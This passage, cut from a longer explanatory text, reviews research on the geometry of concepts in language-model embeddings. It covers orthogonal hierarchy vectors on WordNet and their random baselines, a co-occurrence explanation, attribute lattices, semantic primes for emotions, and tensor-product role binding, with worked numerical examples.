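| Any bird, (2, 1, −4) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Any fish, (2, −4, 1) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
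| Anything else, (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 1, 0), the refinement. Adding the refinement raises the scores of birds by 1, lowers those of fish by 4 and leaves other scores unchanged, so it changes which animal the output is about. The "animal" vector must not affect that choice. If the refinement had a component along the "animal" vector, making the output more animal-like would also favour one kind of animal. The two vectors must therefore be at right angles, as they are in this example.

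By the same reasoning, the contrast between birds and fish is at right angles to "animal" and to the contrast between animals and plants. Successive refinements, from organism to animal and from animal to bird, are also at right angles to each other. Sibling concepts, however, should be similar because they share their parent's vector. In the example, "bird" and "fish" have a cosine of 0.8.

### The test on WordNet

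For each synset, Park and colleagues collected the words at or below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" counts towards both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. A concept as specific as "owl" would rarely have 50 words, so the test covers the broader part of the hierarchy.

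They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for a direction u along which the concept's words have similar values but lie far from the rest of the vocabulary:

u ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹ mean(g_w),  ℓ_w = (u · mean(g_w)) u

Here g_w are the whitened vectors of the concept's words, and u is a unit vector. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, often far more than the number of words for a concept, so the covariance estimate needs a statistical correction.

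As with a linear probe, the most important test is on words left out of the estimate. Park and colleagues estimated each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested the other 30%. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. Held-out members were close to 1 and random words were close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, held-out members also fell to about 0, so the original result depends on which vector belongs to which word.

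They also added vectors for contrasts between parent concepts to the activation vector and computed how the log odds changed. For "plant to animal", for example, they measured the odds of an animal word against a plant word, and those of a reptile word against a mammal word:

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast that should stay the same | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
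| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the standard deviations (after the ± signs) show that the odds between individual pairs of words do change. A shift of 1.22 multiplies the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by 3.4. The test is also weaker than the interventions on earlier layers. The edit comes right before the output, so its effect is a dot product of fixed vectors that is the same for every text, and the test can't show whether the model uses the concept in its own computation. The vectors also came from all of each concept's words, with none held out.

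To test the theorem, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the vector from that parent to its child. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, as predicted. Results for Llama 3 8B were largely the same.

### Random words and opposite emotions

The first version of the study, which won a prize at a 2024 workshop, had few baselines. A 2024 forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reran the study's code on two sets of word lists that should not have produced the same geometry. One set had a list of related words for each of six emotions, such as joy and sadness. The other had five lists of about 100 random words, including a list that began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly".

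In the plots, words for joy clustered around 0 on the axis for sadness, contrary to the post's prediction that opposites would have negative values. The random lists produced similar right angles and formed simplices like those of the animal categories.

The post attributes this to the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions this is about 0.022, so roughly 95% of random pairs have cosines within 0.04 of 0. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space also almost always form simplices, because three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Finding a simplex is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents the category.

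The argument about opposites is weaker. Kiho Park replied that the plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. He estimated one from the post's lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. This is about ten standard deviations above 0, so the two are clearly related, but the post expected a negative cosine. A positive value makes sense because both are emotions and appear in similar texts. An experimenter can still steer from sadness to joy along the difference between their vectors.

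Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version that included them.

### What nested lists produce without any meaning

One baseline in the revised version replaces each parent with a randomly chosen concept. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, but when the child's vector is at right angles to the parent's, the refinement (the child's vector minus the parent's) is not at right angles to the parent's. For example, if the parent is (1, 0) and the child is (0, 1), the refinement is (−1, 1), whose cosine with the parent is −0.71. The measured cosines with random parents were also far from 0, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain why refinements are nearly at right angles to their real parents.

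The second baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors but keeps the nesting of the lists. In Park's example, the child list is "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent list adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The refinements were again at right angles to their parents, although the lists were meaningless.

An example with plain averages shows why. Suppose the six words have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The parent is the average of all six, and the child is the average of the first three. The dot product of the child and the parent is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6, or 1/6. The dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × 1/6 × 1/6, also 1/6. The refinement is the child minus the parent, so its dot product with the parent is 1/6 − 1/6, or 0.

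Park and colleagues broke the nesting by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of the words, so a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's sample. The cosines stayed near 0 for the original vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. The calculation with averages predicts a similar shift for long lists of unrelated words, to −0.24 if the child has half of its parent's words and to −0.16 if it has a quarter.

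This control shows that the words of a WordNet concept have something in common in Gemma's vectors, so different samples give similar estimates, but it doesn't show that the parent concept is a sensible grouping. Suppose an invented parent combines birds, tools and emotions. Each of these is a real cluster, and if their average vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, the refinements from the parent to each of them will also be at right angles to the parent. Estimating the vectors from only 70% of the words would change little. A stricter control would group real categories at random as well as shuffling words.

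Two other tests can detect an invented parent. The first estimates "animal" without any birds and checks whether birds still score close to 1, like holding out a whole branch when training a probe. The second measures how similar siblings are. Park and colleagues found that concepts close together in WordNet had similar vectors. After shuffling, parents still resembled their children because of the nesting, but siblings' vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. Their sibling results are therefore better evidence for the hierarchy than the right angles that the theorem predicts.

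### How far the criticism reaches

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the criticism in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (December 2024). They found similar right angles and polytopes with random, untrained unembedding vectors, and attributed this partly to whitening. They argue that if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all token vectors at right angles to each other, and the theorem would hold for any invented hierarchy.

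Their example has six tokens, the letters a to f. The first three are "bleggs" and the others are "rubes", and a is also a "lant", a special kind of blegg. They define the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c, so the refinement from "blegg" to "lant" is −b − c. The dot product of these two vectors is −2 instead of the 0 required by the theorem's first statement. Defining the blegg vector as the average (a + b + c)/3 makes the dot product 0 and corrects the example.

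Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't put them all at right angles to one another. Golechha and colleagues reply that random vectors in a large space come close enough to right angles, and conclude that the original results are ["trivially true in high-dimensional spaces"]. That criticism is fair for the simplices and for the right angles between concepts with nested word lists, but too strong for the results on held-out words and similar siblings, which disappear when the vectors are shuffled.

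Unrelated concepts may also be at right angles without whitening. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a simplified model of language in which such concepts often end up nearly at right angles under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective doesn't require it. If this holds for real language models, an experimenter who skips whitening still needs a baseline.

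When two arrangements of concepts are compared, the baseline correlation can be above 0, and randomly reassigning the labels measures it. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared how Gemma 2 2B arranges words for states of water, such as "icy" and "boiling", with how it arranges temperatures. Within each domain, the study took the differences between concepts and measured how similar these differences were to one another. The two patterns of similarity had a rank correlation of 0.62. Randomly reassigning the labels still gave 0.31 on average, because two differences that share an endpoint are similar whatever the labels.

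### The same hierarchy from word counts

Park and colleagues derived their geometry from what concept vectors should do when added to an activation vector. Nava and Wyart offer a simpler explanation, in which the geometry follows from how often words appear near each other. They start from word2vec, whose vectors are largely determined by a table of co-occurrences. The entry for words i and j is

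M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur close together and P_i and P_j are the words' own frequencies. The entry is 0 if they meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they meet three times as often.

We turn the table into word vectors by finding its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that gives the same list times a constant when multiplied by the table. The constant is called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of all the words' values on that coordinate. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues therefore account for most of the variation.

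Nava and Wyart assume that, on average, an entry depends only on how many links separate the two words in the tree. They fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

to real text, where d is the number of links. The values are 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.572 for one link, 0.166 for two, 0.048 for three and 0.014 for four.

In the seven-word organism tree, "bird" and "fish" are siblings under "animal". One pattern assigns +1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to every other word. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives f(0) − f(2), or 1.80, for "bird" and −1.80 for "fish". Every other word is equally far from both, so its result is 0. The product is 1.80 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80.

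For the contrast between plants and animals, give "flower" and "tree" +1, "bird" and "fish" −1, "plant" +x, "animal" −x and "organism" 0. The rows for "flower" and "plant" return

- flower: f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) + x (f(1) − f(3)) = 2.105 + 0.524x
- plant: 2 (f(1) − f(3)) + x (f(0) − f(2)) = 1.047 + 1.801x

For this to be an eigenvector, the first result must equal the eigenvalue and the second must equal x times the eigenvalue. Both hold when x is about 1.15 and the eigenvalue about 2.71. The remaining eigenvectors follow in the same way:

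| Pattern across the seven words | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All words positive | 3.47 |
| Plant side against animal side | 2.71 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| "Organism" against the four lowest words | 1.73 |
| "Plant", "bird" and "fish" against "animal", "flower" and "tree" | 1.20 |
| "Plant" and "animal" against the other five | 1.06 |

The broad split comes before the fine ones because six words contribute to it and words on the same side reinforce one another, while only two words contribute to the contrast between birds and fish. Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits appear in this order in any tree where every word above the lowest level has two children and all branches are equally deep, as long as co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. The fitted curve affects only details, such as the value of 1.73 for "organism" against the lowest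 words, which is so close to 1.80 that a little noise could reverse the order.

The hierarchy is much harder to see in individual distances. With this curve, "bird" has a cosine of 0.085 with "fish" and 0.007 with "flower", which gives distances of 1.90 and 1.98. An experimenter comparing pairs of words could easily miss such a difference in real data, but the eigenvectors combine it across many pairs.

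### Testing the co-occurrence theory

Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each top word. They compared the theory's eigenvectors with those of word2vec vectors and of whitened Gemma 2B unembedding vectors. Since "bird against fish" and "flower against tree" have the same eigenvalue, any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector, and matching eigenvectors one by one would fail. They therefore compared the spaces spanned by the top k eigenvectors:

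alignment(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

The columns of U are the top k eigenvectors from the data, those of V are the top k from the theory, and the double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. The alignment is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 for random spaces. Word2vec and Gemma both scored well above their scores with shuffled labels for trees under "organism", for trees under "cognition" and across the other top words. Gemma's results were similar without whitening, which counts against the idea that whitening creates the structure.

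They then repeated Park and colleagues' right-angle test on Gemma and on artificial vectors computed from the fitted curve, again using 70% of the words for each concept. In both, refinements were nearly at right angles to their parents, while randomly assigned parents gave clearly different values. The artificial vectors have no mechanism for steering outputs, so the right angles alone can't show that Gemma has one.

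The artificial vectors do have WordNet's structure built in, however, because the curve takes distances in the tree as its input. They show that the right angles follow if similarity falls with distance in the tree. The word2vec comparison addresses whether real text is regular enough to meet that condition. Its result agrees with Aspillaga and colleagues' probes, which recovered hypernyms from word2vec nearly as well as from the best language model.

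Neither comparison proves that Gemma learned its hierarchy from counts of word pairs. Nava and Wyart's theory covers word2vec, and they leave extending it to transformer training for future work. They also excluded words with several senses, which a language model has to interpret from context.

The explanation may not extend to other relations. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) tested whether pairs like "wheel" and "car" share one direction for "part of" in Llama 2's unembedding vectors. Some pairs aligned weakly with a common direction, but different classes of parts had very different directions. This doesn't directly contradict the results on is-a links, because Park and colleagues' theory has no single is-a direction either. In their theory, each child has its own refinement, and only the angle between that refinement and the parent is fixed.

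### Whether a statistical origin makes the hierarchy less symbolic

Nava and Wyart write that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". A hierarchy that is a by-product of text could still be symbolic, because a structure's origin doesn't determine its form. For example, a network could learn the two-unit code for Ann and Bill entirely from statistics, and the code would still have discrete values and follow a rule. Whether a concept is discrete or combines by rule depends on the vectors and on what later computation does with them.

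The statistical explanation removes one argument for symbols, which was that such an orderly geometry must come from a mechanism for handling categories. The geometry is about equally likely with or without such a mechanism, so it barely helps to show whether a model has one. Evidence for a mechanism has to come from interventions, such as the swaps that Sakata and colleagues made using linear maps between levels of a hierarchy.

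The two theories also differ on whether concepts are discrete. In Park and colleagues' exact version, every animal word has the same score for "animal". In the co-occurrence theory, a word's score depends on its position in the tree. On the axis that separates plants from animals, "plant" is about 15% further from zero than "flower". Real co-occurrences also vary between words at the same level. An experimenter could check whether the scores of the held-out words for "bird" follow people's ratings of how typical each bird is, after accounting for word frequency. If they do, the scatter that Park and colleagues attribute to imperfect training is partly graded membership.

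Even if the hierarchical geometry were exact, it would not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn. If the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement, inheritance is easy, because anything in the model that responds to the "animal" vector will also respond to "bird". But the refinement only helps define "bird", and Fodor and Pylyshyn did not count the parts of a definition as constituents. To count as rule-based combination, the same refinement would have to work with different parent concepts.

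Words that often appear in texts near words from a different branch of the tree could show whether a model's vectors reflect more than counts of word pairs. "Whale" is one candidate, because WordNet puts whales under mammals but texts often mention them alongside fish and the sea. If "whale" is closer to "mammal" relative to "fish" in a language model than in word2vec, pair counts alone don't explain the difference. The model could still have learned it from text, such as from sentences saying that whales are mammals.

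## Testing whether concepts are built from attributes or semantic primes

In the tests of hierarchy, the part that turns "animal" into "bird" is the difference between their vectors, and it has no name. A stronger claim is that a concept's vector breaks down into parts that researchers can name in advance, either attributes such as "has feathers" or semantic primes such as "feel" and "bad". Testing this requires a list of parts and a rule for building concepts from them.

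### A lattice from four animals

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, supplies such a rule. It starts from a table of objects and yes-or-no attributes:

| | Has feathers | Can fly | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguin | yes | no | yes |
| Bat | no | yes | no |
| Trout | no | no | yes |

A formal concept is a set of objects paired with the set of all attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes.

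To find the concepts by hand, take any set of attributes, list the animals that have all of them, and then list everything these animals share. "Has feathers" picks out the owl and the penguin. Both also lay eggs, so the attribute set grows to "has feathers, lays eggs". Starting from "can fly, lays eggs" leaves only the owl, which has all three attributes. The eight possible sets of attributes lead to five concepts:

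| Objects | Shared attributes |
|---|---|
| Owl, penguin, bat, trout | None |
| Owl, penguin, trout | Lays eggs |
| Owl, penguin | Has feathers, lays eggs |
| Owl, bat | Can fly |
| Owl | Has feathers, can fly, lays eggs |

One concept is below another if its objects are a subset of the other's. The five concepts then form a lattice, meaning any two have a meet (the most general concept below both) and a join (the most specific concept above both). The meet of the feathered animals and the fliers is the owl. Their join is the top concept, which contains all four animals, because the owl, the penguin and the bat share no attribute that the trout lacks. The owl is directly below two concepts, which could not happen in a tree.

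### Attributes as half-spaces

Bo Xiong linked this method to the linear representation hypothesis in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. Each attribute m gets a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d_m ≥ τ_m

Each attribute has a flat boundary that divides the space into two half-spaces. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional space, animals that can fly are to the right of a vertical line and animals with feathers are above a horizontal one. The owl is then in the upper right, the penguin in the upper left, the bat in the lower right and the trout in the lower left. A graded version replaces the threshold with a sigmoid, which gives each object a probability of having the attribute.

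The study's main theorem is that such directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. This holds for any vectors and any directions, including those of an untrained network, because every yes-or-no table produces a lattice. That step is described in the proof as a standard result. An animal table filled in by flipping coins would also produce a lattice. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that language models have what Xiong calls a "symbolic backbone". Evidence for that has to come from measurements showing that the half-spaces match real attributes and that their order matches real is-a links.

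In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) had already built lattices from models that fill in missing words. They did not start from human-defined concepts, so they could find groupings that no inventory lists. The newer study uses human-defined concepts as a fixed target, so it cannot find such groupings.

### Recovering the attributes

The measurements cover Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The concepts come from five parts of WordNet, which range from 1,009 concepts (events) to 7,704 (plants) and have 60 to 184 attributes each. The attribute labels come from GPT-4o, so the match partly compares language models with each other.

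Each concept's vector is an average over the tokens of its name at the last layer, and then over its synonyms, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". The direction for an attribute comes from linear discriminant analysis:

d_m = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of concepts with and without the attribute, Σ₊ and Σ₋ are their covariance matrices, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average readings. A simpler "mean" baseline uses only the groups' centres. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the three models, in percent:

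| Domain | Random | Mean | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45–45 | 50–64 | 82–83 |
| Plants | 47–48 | 51–63 | 82–83 |
| Food | 46–46 | 51–68 | 78–80 |
| Events | 48–49 | 52–64 | 70–72 |
| Cognition | 49–50 | 56–68 | 74–75 |

Xiong suggests that models do better on animals, plants and food because the attributes in these domains are more concrete. Larger Llama 3 models, up to 70 billion parameters, improved only modestly on these three domains but much more on events and cognition.

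The study doesn't explain how it produced the random baseline. The baseline's precision and recall are both about 50%, as expected from a rule that ignores the labels. Comparison with it therefore rules out the possibility that any direction would work equally well, but ruling out memorisation would require a control with shuffled labels. Food, events and cognition each have fewer than 4,097 concepts, so a linear classifier on Llama's 4,096 units could fit any labels for them. Memorisation is probably not the main explanation, however, because Xiong estimated the directions on a training set, and events, the smallest domain and the easiest to memorise, has the lowest scores.

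A more serious concern is that the names can contain clues to the attributes. WordNet's animals include the barn owl, and the average of the token vectors for "barn owl" includes the vector for "owl". A classifier given only the words in each name could predict that barn owls have feathers because other owls do. Comparing the scores with those of such a classifier would show how much the model's vectors add. Another useful test would be to hold out all owls from the training data at once.

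### From attributes to is-a links

Xiong's second test tries to recover WordNet's is-a links from the attributes. Each concept gets a profile, which lists its readings along all the attribute directions, scaled so that the whole list has length 1. The inclusion score then measures how far concept A has the attributes that stand out in concept B:

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(b_m) σ(a_m) / Σ φ(b_m), with φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

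The sums run over all attributes, a_m and b_m are the two concepts' readings for attribute m, and σ is the sigmoid. The function φ gives more weight to attributes with high readings in B. For example, "owl" might have readings of 0.58 for feathers, flight and eggs, while "bird" has 0.71 for feathers and eggs and 0 for flight. "Owl" then scores 0.64 for inclusion in "bird", and "bird" scores 0.61 for inclusion in "owl". This order is correct, since an owl is a kind of bird.

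The score works less well with many attributes, because scaling the profile to length 1 makes each reading small. Suppose there are 100 attributes with readings of either +0.1 or −0.1, and "bird" has 50 positive ones. Its score for inclusion in itself is 0.5018. An invented concept with 60 positive attributes, only 10 of them shared with "bird", scores 0.5036 for inclusion in "bird". It lacks 40 of the 50 attributes of "bird" but scores higher because it has more attributes overall. Real profiles are less even, but the score clearly depends in part on the number of attributes. More specific concepts tend to have more attributes, so the score could often get the direction of an is-a link right without matching any particular attribute.

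On this test, Llama scored 68–77% across the five domains, Gemma 66–76% and Mistral 57–72%. The linear method beat the mean baseline everywhere except on plants in Mistral, where it scored 57.1% and the baseline 60.5%. For food, the random baseline has a precision of 25%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 33.3% in two of the models. A classifier gets these figures if it gives the same answer to every pair in a balanced test and the scores are averaged over both answers. Chance is therefore about 50%, so the gap between 33% and Llama's 75% on food overstates the result.

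WordNet is also a weak test of whether the structure is a lattice. Its animal domain has 7,342 concepts and 7,473 hypernym links, which means few concepts have more than one parent. A tree would therefore match these links almost as well as a lattice.

The third test, on meets and joins, has a more basic problem. A meet must have every attribute that either concept has, and a join only those they share. The study's graded formulas reverse this by taking the smaller reading of each attribute for the meet and the larger one for the join. In the animal table, the meet of "has feathers, lays eggs" and "can fly" should be the owl, but taking the smaller values gives "no" for every attribute, which describes the top concept. Taking the smaller value for the meet would be right if the profiles listed objects, but they list attributes.

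The formulas nevertheless ranked WordNet's meets and joins higher than both baselines did, on 200 pairs of concepts per domain. The published examples suggest that the formulas may be finding related words. The top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony" and "stallion", although no pony is a zebra. Those for the join of "dog" and "wolf" include "pet", which doesn't apply to wolves.

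### Attributes that people listed

In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) started from a collection by Ken McRae and colleagues, in which participants wrote down attributes of 541 concepts, such as that a rose is red and smells sweet. Such lists leave out a lot, and participants mentioned that tigers have teeth, for example, but not that cats do. Oneata and colleagues dropped rare attributes and merged similar ones, which left 278. They then had GPT-4o decide which of these applied to each of 1,854 concepts. The number of concepts marked as laying eggs rose from 39 to 83, and the number marked as tasting good rose from 28 to 335.

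To check GPT-4o's answers for ten attributes, the researchers compared them with the human lists and found that they included 94–100% of what people had written. This shows that GPT-4o rarely misses an attribute that people consider obvious, but the comparison didn't test whether anyone thinks the 307 additional foods taste good.

Oneata and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each attribute and tested it on new concepts. For language models such as Gemma 2B, they averaged each word's vectors over ten sentences, which also came from GPT-4o. For image models, they averaged over pictures of the concept. They used a second set too, the Binder ratings, for 155 of the concepts. The main score is F1 minus what a probe would get by knowing only how common each attribute is. They call it selectivity, but it has no control task with random labels. For the Binder ratings, which have seven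 levels, the table gives the typical error, so lower is better:

| Model | Learned from | Selectivity on listed attributes | Error on Binder ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| GloVe (one vector per word) | Text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| Swin-V2 | Images only | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP, untrained | Nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |

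The untrained network's 15.4 is a more informative baseline than random guessing because it shows how much a probe can get from the pictures when the network has learned nothing. The trained models do much better. Swin-V2, which was trained without text, comes close to Gemma, and image models also did well on attributes that describe an object's function or general knowledge about it. A probe can therefore read the same attributes from models trained in very different ways.

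One reason may be that the probes detect categories. Everything that tastes good in this set is a food, so a probe that detects food will do fairly well on "tastes good" without any information about taste. Oneata and colleagues correlated how well the probes did on each attribute with how far that attribute's concepts fall into a single broad category. The correlation was 0.54 for Gemma, between 0.41 and 0.59 for the other trained models, and still 0.34 for the untrained network. The easiest attribute was "is mammal", which is itself a category.

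The lattice hypothesis supposes that "bird" is built from attributes such as "has feathers" and "lays eggs", so the attributes come first. A probe for "lays eggs" would score highly on the animals in WordNet if this were true, but it would also score highly if it detected birds and labelled them as egg-laying. In that case the category would come first, and the attribute might have no direction of its own.

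Exceptions can separate the two explanations. A probe for "lays eggs" that relies on categories should give the wrong answer for the platypus, an egg-laying mammal. An experimenter could train the probe on ordinary animals and report its accuracy only on exceptions. Attributes that cut across categories also help. Oneata and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Pia Sommerauer and Antske Fokkens found that word vectors reliably encode "is dangerous", which applies to both tigers and firearms. At least some readable attributes are therefore not just proxies for categories.

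Even genuine attributes may not be independent parts of a concept. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* summarises research which found that human ratings on a wide range of attributes reduce to about three dimensions with little loss of information: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. If "kind", "wise" and "beautiful" all mostly follow the first dimension, a probe for each will work, even though the model may store only that dimension.

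### Semantic primes as the parts of emotions

The theory of semantic primes makes a bolder claim than lists of attributes do, because it holds that analysis stops at the primes. Its supporters paraphrase each word in a short text called an explication, which uses only primes or, if that would make it too long, also includes slightly more complex words called semantic molecules. A simplified explication of sadness might be "this someone thinks: something bad happened; I don't want this; because of this, this someone feels something bad." *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts can take weeks or months to write one explication.

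*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to what happens inside a model. Researchers can find a direction for anger in many models, but explaining a model's angry text by its anger direction is circular. The study proposes that the primes are more basic variables that explain the text. It tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion, and an OLMo model with 7 billion. The primes could be recovered from the models' internal states. In the reference model, editing along a direction based on primes controlled emotion about three times as strongly as the best direction based on appraisals, and about twice as selectively. (Appraisals are a person's judgements of an event, such as whether it is pleasant and who caused it, and a leading theory in psychology uses them to explain emotions.) The model also treated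 an explication as interchangeable with the emotion it describes.

The first result is the weakest evidence because the English words for primes, such as "want", "bad" and "feel", are among the most common in the language, and a model that could not represent them would hardly work. Recovering them would be stronger evidence if the same method failed on equally common words that are not primes, such as "house" or "money".

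The comparison with appraisals is the strongest result because it involves an intervention and a serious alternative. Selectivity matters more than strength, since an experimenter can usually make an edit stronger by making it larger. But beating the best appraisal direction doesn't show that primes are the right parts. "Good" and "bad" are both primes and also the two ends of the main dimension in human ratings, so a direction that combines "feel" and "bad" could work well just because it separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions. The natural controls are a plain positive–negative direction and directions from sets of words that resemble the primes but aren't on the list. A single reference model is also a narrow basis for a theory about all languages and concepts.

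*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), another study of emotions, sets a good standard for such controls. It compares its emotion directions with 50 random directions, scaled to the same length and added with the same strength, and also tests a positive–negative direction. In each model, it compares erasing the space spanned by seven emotion dimensions with erasing 50 random seven-dimensional spaces. Two spaces with the same number of dimensions can contain very different shares of an activation vector, so the study also adjusts how much it removes to make the changes similar in size. Otherwise, erasing emotions might do more damage just because it is a bigger edit. Even edits of equal size can affect later layers to different degrees.

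The third result, interchangeability, concerns what the model understands. Baartmans and colleagues describe a related test for judging explications. They hide a word in an ambiguous passage and measure how much more probable a language model finds it once it has seen the explication:

Δ = log p(word | passage, explication) − log p(word | passage)

They then remove the last lines of the explication one at a time. If the word doesn't become less probable, those lines were unnecessary. A good score shows that the model can get from the paraphrase to the word, but not that it stores the word's meaning as a combination of primes. A dictionary definition that avoids primes would probably also make "sad" more probable. The test would support primes only if explications did better than definitions of similar length and accuracy.

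Writing explications is a separate skill. Baartmans and colleagues found that Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters consistently struggled to write valid ones, even with three examples in the prompt. GPT-4o kept to the primes better, but its explication of "rough" used the non-primes "contact" and "points", and fits "pointy" better. After training on the task, models of the same two sizes outperformed GPT-4o. Poor explications don't count against primes inside the models, since people also fluently use words they can't define.

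A model may represent an emotion as a whole concept instead of building it from primes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of whole emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that causally influence its outputs. If a model has a direction for sadness, steering along any direction that overlaps with it will change how sad the text is, whether or not the model built sadness from "bad" and "feel". To test whether the primes contribute something of their own, an experimenter could remove the part of a prime-based direction that lies along the emotion directions, then check whether the rest still controls emotion.

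### A basis or a description that fits

A set of parts can describe vectors perfectly without being the parts that the model uses. For example, the owl could be at (1, 1), the penguin at (1, 0), the bat at (0, 1) and the trout at (0, 0), where the first number represents feathers and the second represents flight. The directions p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.5, −0.5) describe the same points just as exactly, with the owl as 2p, the penguin as p + q, the bat as p − q and the trout as 0. If later layers use feathers and flight separately, adding (0, 1) to the penguin's vector should change the model's answer to "Can it fly?" but not to "Does it have feathers?". The same edit should also make the model answer that the trout can fly. If the edit changes both answers, or works only for birds, the attributes are just a convenient description.

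Neither Xiong nor Oneata and colleagues made such edits, so their results are about how concepts can be described. They show that linear directions can recover many attributes, some probably through categories. Xiong's yes-or-no thresholds also come from the classifier, and the model may use the readings as continuous values. The prime study goes further because it changes the model's outputs, but it changes the emotion in them, and a direction can do this without being made of the parts it is named after.

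*Faithful by Definition* (Xing and Cambria, 2026) describes a system whose answers are guaranteed to depend on primes. A trained parser turns a description of an event into an explication with twelve slots, and fixed rules, taken from published definitions, choose the emotion from the explication alone. Changing a slot can therefore change the answer only in ways that the rules specify. The system's accuracy was 0.33 on a small test set, and 0.48 on the cases it answered. Xing and Cambria consider the difference from an ordinary "black-box" classifier insignificant. The system shows how primes could be used as a basis, but it doesn't test whether language models use them that way by themselves.

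An explication also specifies who did what to whom, which a sum of directions does not. "Someone did something bad to me" could be part of an explication of anger, and "I did something bad to someone" part of one of guilt. Both contain the same primes, so their prime directions add up to the same vector, just as the summed word vectors were the same whether the cat or the mouse did the catching. An experimenter could swap "I" and "someone" in such sentences and check whether the model's vector moves from anger towards guilt while the readings for the individual primes stay the same.

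## Testing for symbols that occupy roles

A sum of word vectors doesn't record who did what to whom. It would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Language models can tell such pairs apart, so their vectors must also contain information about positions. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network connects each element with its position.

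A model could distinguish a sentence with cats as the subject from one with cats as the object by having a separate vector for each word in each position. But 10,000 nouns in 50 grammatical positions would need 500,000 vectors, and the two vectors for cats might have nothing in common. A symbol system has one symbol for "cats", one for "subject", and a rule that combines any filler (such as a noun) with any role (such as a grammatical position). To test for this, the reference set has to contain a list of fillers and a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions they can occupy.

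### Binding and unbinding

Smolensky's tensor product representations use one such rule. Suppose the filler vectors are (1, 2) for "cats" and (3, 1) for "dogs", and the role vectors are (1, 0) for the subject and (1, 1) for the object. The verb is the same in both sentences, so we leave it out.

To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. This gives a small grid, with one row for each number in the filler vector. We then add up the grids:

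| Sentence | Subject grid (rows) | Object grid (rows) | Sum (rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (4, 3), (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |

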